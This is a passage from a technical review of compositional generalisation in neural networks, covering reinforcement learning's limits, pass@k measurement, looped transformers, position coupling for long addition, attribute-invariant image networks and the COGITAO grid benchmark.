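Pretraining data may have included similar expressions or programs. To control for this, Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, trained small transformers from scratch on two letter-string operations. One replaced each letter according to a fixed table, and the other moved the first letter to the end.

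When pretraining included only repeated operations (replace-replace and shift-shift), the models scored 0% on pairs that mixed the two. Reinforcement learning did not raise this score, even when it used mixed pairs. When mixed pairs made up 2.5% of the pretraining data, accuracy reached 75% before any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then added at most 10 percentage points.

Although this is a severe test of prior exposure, it doesn't test composition fairly, because the second instruction always matches the first when a training set contains only repeated operations. A model can therefore ignore the second instruction and do the first operation twice. As with DataAlchemy's missing pairs, nothing in training penalises that shortcut. The starting models that did well in the other studies had far more varied training.

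Ni and colleagues also give a formula for the best result that reinforcement learning can reach when a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. If Q is the starting probability of a right answer, the final probability is

aQ / (1 − Q + aQ),

where a is larger when the penalty is weaker. This multiplies the odds of a right answer by a. With a = 10, a starting accuracy of 10% becomes 53% and one of 90% becomes 99%, but 0.1% becomes only 1%, and zero stays zero.

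They conclude that reinforcement learning cannot discover completely new solutions. The formula supports this only for a fixed starting model and one problem at a time. In a real network, all problems share weights, so learning to solve easier ones can raise Q on a problem the model has never solved.

### New ability or more reliable use

A rise in accuracy can mean that a model has gained an ability or that it uses an old one more often. To tell them apart, researchers give the model many attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

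pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose training raises a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt from 5% to 50%. With 128 attempts, the model would almost always succeed even before training, so it already had the ability. If the untrained model still fails after very many attempts, it is more plausible that training added a new ability.

By this measure, Fu and Liu's gains on the older tests mostly reflect more reliable use of existing skills, because rewards improved the first answer but made little difference when the models had many attempts. Cheng and colleagues found both patterns. The benefit of reinforcement learning had largely disappeared by 32 attempts for the model that had imitated combined questions, but it was still clear at 512 for the model that had learned the two skills separately.

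The strongest evidence of a new ability comes from another experiment in the bouncing-ball study. Sun and colleagues invented a programming language for puzzles in which a program sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. On one family of 100 test puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none in 128 attempts at each. After 12,800 failures, its average success rate was very probably below 0.03%. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because no attempt earned a reward. The researchers first rewarded the model for each test its program passed, and later only for programs that passed every test. For about 450 steps after that change, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, and then its accuracy rose abruptly to almost 100%. The same partial rewards failed on a harder family of puzzles.

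Countdown is an intermediate case. The starting model could already write expressions with the held-out patterns, but it almost never did so for puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times the training budget. Reinforcement learning seems to have taught the model when to use patterns it could already write.

Average accuracy, the measure behind the data-structure, bouncing-ball and chained-problem results above, cannot show whether training created a new ability. Even pass@k can mislead when a problem has several steps. Suppose a starting model completes each half of a problem 1% of the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 10,000 attempts, so 128 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training raises both rates to 90%, the model solves the whole problem 81% of the time. This looks like a new ability, although the starting model could already do each half occasionally. Researchers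 could detect this by measuring how often the starting model completes the first half, and how often it completes the second half when restarted from its own correct halfway points, then multiplying the two rates.

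## Architectures that reuse computation or separate attributes

A network's architecture can make some combinations hard to learn. A transformer with 24 layers performs 24 rounds of processing before each output token, however many steps the problem needs. A chain of thought allows more processing because each written token starts another pass through the layers. Researchers have also tried running the same layers several times before each token, changing how the network represents positions, and giving each attribute of a picture its own part of the network.

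### Running the same layers twice

Suppose a four-layer transformer is asked for the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*, and it stores both of the facts it needs in layer 2. That layer can retrieve John Lennon, but no later layer stores the fact that he married Yoko Ono, so the transformer cannot reach the answer.

A looped transformer sends the output of layer 4 back to layer 1. On the second pass, layer 2 receives "Lennon" and can retrieve Yoko Ono. If f is the whole stack of layers and h⁽⁰⁾ is the input, the computation is

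h⁽ʳ⁺¹⁾ = f(h⁽ʳ⁾), for r = 0, 1, ..., R − 1.

A transformer that loops through its L layers R times does as much processing as one with L × R layers but stores only L layers of weights. An ordinary transformer could store the fact about the marriage again in a later layer, but this second copy lowers the training loss only if some training question uses that fact as its second hop.

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Loop, Think, & Generalize* with 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities. Training included every fact separately, plus 273,600 two-hop questions built from only 95% of the facts. The test questions combined facts from the other 5%. A four-layer transformer without looping failed completely. With two loops, the same design learned to answer the test questions after about 7,000 passes through the training data, and with four loops after about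 2,000.

The gain remains when computation and data are equal. An ordinary eight-layer transformer does as much processing as two loops of four layers and has twice as many layers of weights, but it never scored above zero. On the held-out facts, it retrieved the bridge entity only in layer 7 or later, too late for the second hop.

### A bridge entity that the next loop cannot use

Looping does not always enable a transformer to combine facts it saw only separately in training. In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built two sets of 5,000 facts that shared the same relations but had no entities in common. They trained on all the facts, but only on two-hop questions from the first set. A transformer with two loops scored 71.1% on new two-hop questions from the first set and 8.3% on those from the second.

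After one loop, the transformer's output layer gave the correct bridge entity a probability of almost exactly 1 in both sets, so the first hop was not the cause. But the internal state did not closely resemble the entity's embedding, the vector that represents the entity in the input. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, was 0.33 for the first set and 0.27 for the second.

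A small example shows how both results are possible. Let the embedding of "Bob" be (1, 0, 0) and that of "Carol" be (0, 1, 0), and suppose the state after the first loop is (10, 0, 30). The output layer takes the dot product of the state and each embedding, which gives Bob a score of 10 and Carol a score of 0, so Bob's probability is above 99.99%. But the state points mostly along the third axis, and its cosine similarity with Bob's embedding is only 0.32. Layers that learned to look up facts from (1, 0, 0) may not respond correctly to this state.

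Fu and colleagues confirmed this explanation without retraining the transformer. Between loops, they mixed the state with the embedding of its most probable entity. A 10% share of the embedding raised accuracy on the second set from 8.3% to 25.9%, and a share of about 50% brought accuracy on both sets close to 100%. Writing "Bob" in a chain of thought should help similarly, because the next pass starts from Bob's ordinary embedding.

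Their architecture, DiscoLoop, builds in this correction at every position:

h̃ = h + α × norm(Σ_v p_v e_v).

Here p_v is the probability that the output layer assigns to token v, e_v is that token's embedding, "norm" rescales the sum to a standard size, and α sets how much of the rescaled sum to add. DiscoLoop was nearly perfect on both sets. An ordinary transformer with the same computation and twice as many layers of weights scored below 20% on the first set and about zero on the second. When training also included three-hop questions from the first set, DiscoLoop reached about 65% on three-hop questions from the second, while the plain looped transformer stayed near zero.

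The plain looped transformer's 8.3% is consistent with the better results of Kohli and colleagues, because their test was easier. They trained on about seven two-hop questions per eligible fact, compared with two here, and withheld 5% of facts from such questions rather than half. More varied questions might also have taught the plain looped transformer to produce usable states.

DiscoLoop's advantage is much smaller in ordinary language modelling. When Fu and colleagues pretrained models with 440 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of text, DiscoLoop averaged 50.5% on seven benchmarks and plain looping averaged 49.3%. The comparison did not include a non-looped model, and the benchmarks do not isolate two-hop reasoning.

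### Longer chains and a hidden shortcut

A looped transformer can also run more loops at test time than it did in training. Kohli and colleagues trained models on chains that grew by one hop whenever accuracy reached 95%. A model trained with six loops learned chains of up to 13 hops, and extra loops at test time extended this to 17. A model trained with eight loops learned chains of up to 16 hops, and extra loops extended this to 24. When all models trained on chains of up to 12 hops, those with six loops reached 14 hops and those with eight reached 19, so longer training chains do not fully explain the eight-loop models' advantage. Ordinary transformers with 8, 16 and 24 layers did not generalize to chains longer than those in training.

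Models had appeared to do much better on an earlier version of the dataset. Those trained on up to 40 hops seemed to solve 80-hop chains, but copying internal states between problems showed that their answers depended mainly on the last few relations. This shortcut worked because different starting points can lead to the same answer. For example, many people's mothers were born in France, so "the capital of the country where this person's mother was born" is often Paris. Kohli and colleagues removed the shortcut by making every relation one-to-one, so that no relation linked two entities to the same third one.

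### Graphs, nested logic and family relations

Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, tested a single looped layer on three yes/no tasks, for which guessing scores 50%.

- **Graph reachability** asks whether a path of arrows leads from one node to another. Attention can pass only between connected nodes, so information travels at most one arrow per loop.
- **Nested logic** asks for the value of an expression such as !((T&F)|(!(T|F))), which is true.
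- **Relational text** gives shuffled sentences such as "Alice is the parent of Bob", some of them irrelevant, and asks whether a stated relation between two people is correct.

| Task | Largest problems in training | Accuracy on larger problems, with enough loops |
|---|---|---|
| Graph reachability | 5 arrows | 100% up to 8 arrows, chance at 10 |
| Nested logic | 8 levels | Above 90% at 14 levels |
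| Relational text | 5 relations | At least 66% at 6 and 7 relations, near chance at 9 |

On the graph task, the looped model averaged 75% on paths longer than those in training, compared with 57% for a fixed-depth transformer with four times as many parameters. Part of this gap may be unavoidable, because a six-layer network with attention restricted to connected nodes cannot detect a path of eight arrows. On nested logic, the looped model scored 95% and a fixed-depth transformer with 6.4 times as many parameters scored 97%. On relational text, the looped model came within two points of a transformer four times its size. Looping saved parameters on these last two tasks but did not improve generalisation to larger problems.

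Chen also tested whether it helps to train the model on its answer after every loop. If ŷ_t is the answer after loop t, y the right answer and ℓ the loss, the training loss is

L(α) = (1 − α) ℓ(ŷ_T, y) + (α/T) Σ_t ℓ(ŷ_t, y).

With α = 0, only the answer after the final loop, T, counts. The table gives averages over five runs of a wider version of the graph model.

| α | 12-arrow paths after one loop (%) | 10-arrow paths with enough loops (%) |
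|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 84 |
| 0.1 | 69.4 | 50 |
| 1 | 65.4 | 51 |

Information cannot travel 12 arrows in one loop, so any accuracy above 50% after one loop must come from a shortcut, such as answering "yes" when the starting node has many arrows. Rewarding early answers encouraged these shortcuts, and the models no longer learned to follow long paths.

The result does not show that all supervision of intermediate steps is harmful. Chen asked for the final answer after every loop, even when the model could not yet have worked it out. A fairer target after loop t would be whether a path of at most t arrows exists. The letter-string models that wrote correct intermediate results had targets of this kind and generalised well to new sequences.

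### When to stop looping

Running too many loops can turn a correct answer into a wrong one, a problem known as overthinking. Kohli and colleagues measured the difference between the scores of the correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer. This difference rose over the early loops, peaked and then fell. The peak was lower for longer chains, so a smaller drop could make the answer wrong. Varying the number of loops at random during training slowed the decline.

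They therefore stop the model when two conditions hold:

KL(p_t ‖ p_{t−1}) < 0.01 and H(p_t) < 3.00.

The first condition requires that the answer probabilities p_t have hardly changed since the previous loop. The second limits their entropy H, a measure of uncertainty. An earlier rule used only the first condition and often stopped too soon, when the probabilities had settled temporarily but uncertainty was still high. The entropy limit of 3.00 is loose. Assuming natural logarithms, it is the entropy of about 20 equally likely answers.

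Chen found little harm from extra loops, even at 20 or more. The model's gate initially keeps about 88% of the previous state and takes 12% from the new state. This may protect a correct answer, although the tasks also differ. On the graph task, removing the gate left average accuracy on longer paths similar but made training unreliable, with scores ranging from 62% to 76% across random seeds.

A model can also learn when to stop looping, but the stopping rule it learns may not work on longer problems. Chen trained a Universal Transformer, an early looped design, on paths of at most five arrows, with a penalty for each extra loop. Stopping early worked on those paths, but on paths of 8 to 12 arrows the model used only about 4.5 loops at the relevant nodes and scored no better than chance.

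### Looping in large language models

Running a model twice roughly doubles the compute needed to train it, and a developer could use that compute to train a larger model instead. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that a looped model should be compared with an ordinary model that takes as much compute to train. By that standard, a 2.6-billion-parameter model with four loops should be judged against an ordinary model of about 10.4 billion parameters.

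Loopie has 20 billion parameters, uses about 2 billion of them for each token, and runs each layer twice. The model it was compared with has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion per token. Both were trained on 800 billion tokens, and each training step took about the same time. Loopie overtook the larger model after about 600 billion tokens and finished with a higher average score on eight benchmarks.

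This is good evidence that looping can help at scale, but the researchers estimate that Loopie did about 42% more computation than the other model. It kept up because storing fewer layers freed memory for larger batches, which use the hardware more efficiently. In a separate experiment, the benefit of looping shrank quickly beyond two loops.

The benchmarks cover general knowledge and common sense, so they do not show whether Loopie combines facts better. Its design may not help much with that, because it runs layer 1 twice, then layer 2 twice, and so on, instead of repeating the whole stack. If layer 2 retrieves John Lennon and only layer 1 stores whom he married, the model cannot return to layer 1 to look up his wife. This order makes training efficient but loses part of the benefit of looping for two-hop questions.

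Evidence from models that repeat a whole block of layers is mixed. Kohli and colleagues cite one study of Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, that found little sign of step-by-step reasoning in its internal states. Another study found that the sequences of states leading to right answers could be distinguished from those leading to wrong ones.

### Positions in longer sums

Looping gives a network more steps, but on longer inputs it must also find the right tokens. Attention alone does not register order, so most transformers add information about position. Absolute encodings give each position its own vector, so vectors for positions beyond the training range are never trained. Relative encodings depend only on the distance between two tokens, so a network can apply "look three tokens back" anywhere in the text. Some transformers have no position encoding and infer order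 because each token can attend only to earlier ones.

Relative distances do not solve addition, because the distance between matching digits depends on the length of the numbers. When a network is about to write the last digit of a three-digit sum, the last digit of the first number is five tokens back. In a 200-digit sum it is 202 tokens back.

Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, solve this by giving matching digits the same position number. To add 653 and 49, they pad the second number to 049 and write the answer, 0702, in reverse:

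| Token | 6 | 5 | 3 | + | 0 | 4 | 9 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Coupled position | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

The equals sign has number 9, so the network adds the digits numbered 8 and gets 3 + 9 = 12. It writes 2 and carries 1. The 2 has number 8, so the network next adds the digits numbered 7 and the carry to get 5 + 4 + 1 = 10, then does the same for those numbered 6 to get 6 + 0 + 1 = 7. The last digit is 0. The rule "add the digits numbered one lower" works at any length. The network can also work out the carry locally, by comparing the previous two digits with the digit just written.

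As in the earlier length experiments, the numbering starts at a random point during training. One-layer transformers trained on sums of up to 30 digits had a median accuracy above 95% on sums of up to 200 digits. Transformers with absolute positions or none generalised poorly. The advantage does not come from a larger network or more data. However, the researchers chose each run's best checkpoint by its loss on 200-digit sums, so the result is somewhat optimistic.

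The main limitation is that the designers supply the alignment. In earlier experiments, labels such as a4b2 gave networks similar help, but they doubled the length of the input. Both methods require someone to specify the matching tokens, which is easy for a sum but not for ordinary text. These results therefore do not show that a large language model could learn such an alignment.

### A separate first layer for each attribute

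Image networks can fail on new combinations of attributes because they mix the attributes up, for instance by using colour as a clue to shape. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, tested for this by training more than 5,000 models on six image datasets and varying how many attributes a test picture could share with its closest training picture. If the test picture shows a small blue cube, training in the easier version may include small orange cubes and large blue cubes. In the strictest version, training includes small things, blue things and cubes, but nothing that combines two of these attributes. On two of the datasets, most models were almost perfect when at least two attributes could be shared, but struggled when only one could.

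A network for shape should be invariant to colour. Training a separate network for each attribute encourages this and worked much better than training one network for all, but it added 300% to 600% more parameters. Attribute Invariant Networks separate only the first layer and the final classifier:

fᵢ(x) = gᵢ(m(hᵢ(x))).

Here fᵢ(x) is the network's output for attribute i. Each attribute has its own first layer hᵢ and classifier gᵢ, and all attributes share the large middle part m. Errors in predicting colour therefore never change the first layer for shape. This encourages invariance but does not guarantee it, because the shape layer still receives the coloured pixels.

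The table gives the percentage of strict test pictures for which the network got every attribute right, on four of the datasets.

| Dataset | One network (%) | Attribute Invariant Network (%) | Separate networks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 41.6 | 54.0 | 70.8 |
| I-RAVEN | 11.3 | 66.2 | 76.1 |
| Cars3D | 33.9 | 43.9 | 46.7 |
| CLEVR | 24.7 | 54.3 | 54.0 |

Across all six datasets, Attribute Invariant Networks scored an average of 23.4 points higher than a single network, with 6.4% to 16% more parameters and the same amount of data. However, they require more computation because the shared middle part processes the picture once for each attribute, or three to six times in these experiments. As with looping, reusing weights reduces storage but not computation. The method also needs a label for every attribute, which most photographs lack.

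Networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, generally did worse on these tests than networks trained from scratch. The researchers did not test their design in a large pretrained model.

### New combinations on COGITAO's grids

An architecture that seems well suited to combining steps can still fail to do so. In *COGITAO*, Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues (2026) generated puzzles that require a model to apply named changes, such as "move up, then rotate", to coloured objects on a grid. They trained four kinds of transformer, each with about 1 million parameters, on single changes and some pairs. One was looped and learned when to stop, another had components designed for grids and objects, and a third was a diffusion model, which fills in the tokens of its answer over several rounds. A grid counted as correct only if every cell was right.

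| Transformer | Familiar tasks (%) | New pairs (%) | Three changes in a row (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16.5 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Designed for grids | 59.8 | 0.0 | 8.3 |
| Looped | 81.0 | 0.1 | 7.2 |
| Diffusion | 44.9 | 0.0 | 7.8 |

The last column comes from separate training runs. Larger models, more examples and longer training did not substantially improve generalisation. This fits the image experiments, where more pictures could not replace missing combinations. The models often applied a change they had seen in training instead of the one requested, much as the letter-string models had.

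These results suggest that looping alone is not sufficient for composition, but they do not rule out the looped designs that worked elsewhere. The looped model had to learn when to stop, an approach that also failed on Chen's longer paths, and it lacked DiscoLoop's correction between loops. Training the same model with a fixed number of loops, with and without that correction, would show whether either change helps.

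Large pretrained models did better on similar puzzles but also had trouble with new combinations. Given five examples and plain-word names for the changes, Gemini 3 Pro solved 39 of 50 puzzles when the examples included the required combination and 14 of 50 when they did not. OpenAI's o3 solved 19 and 4, respectively. Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues conclude that scale has not solved the problem. However, Gemini solved 24 of 50 puzzles with longer new combinations, more than with new pairs, so the number of steps cannot fully explain its errors. It may have applied some individual changes incorrectly, which testing each change separately would reveal.
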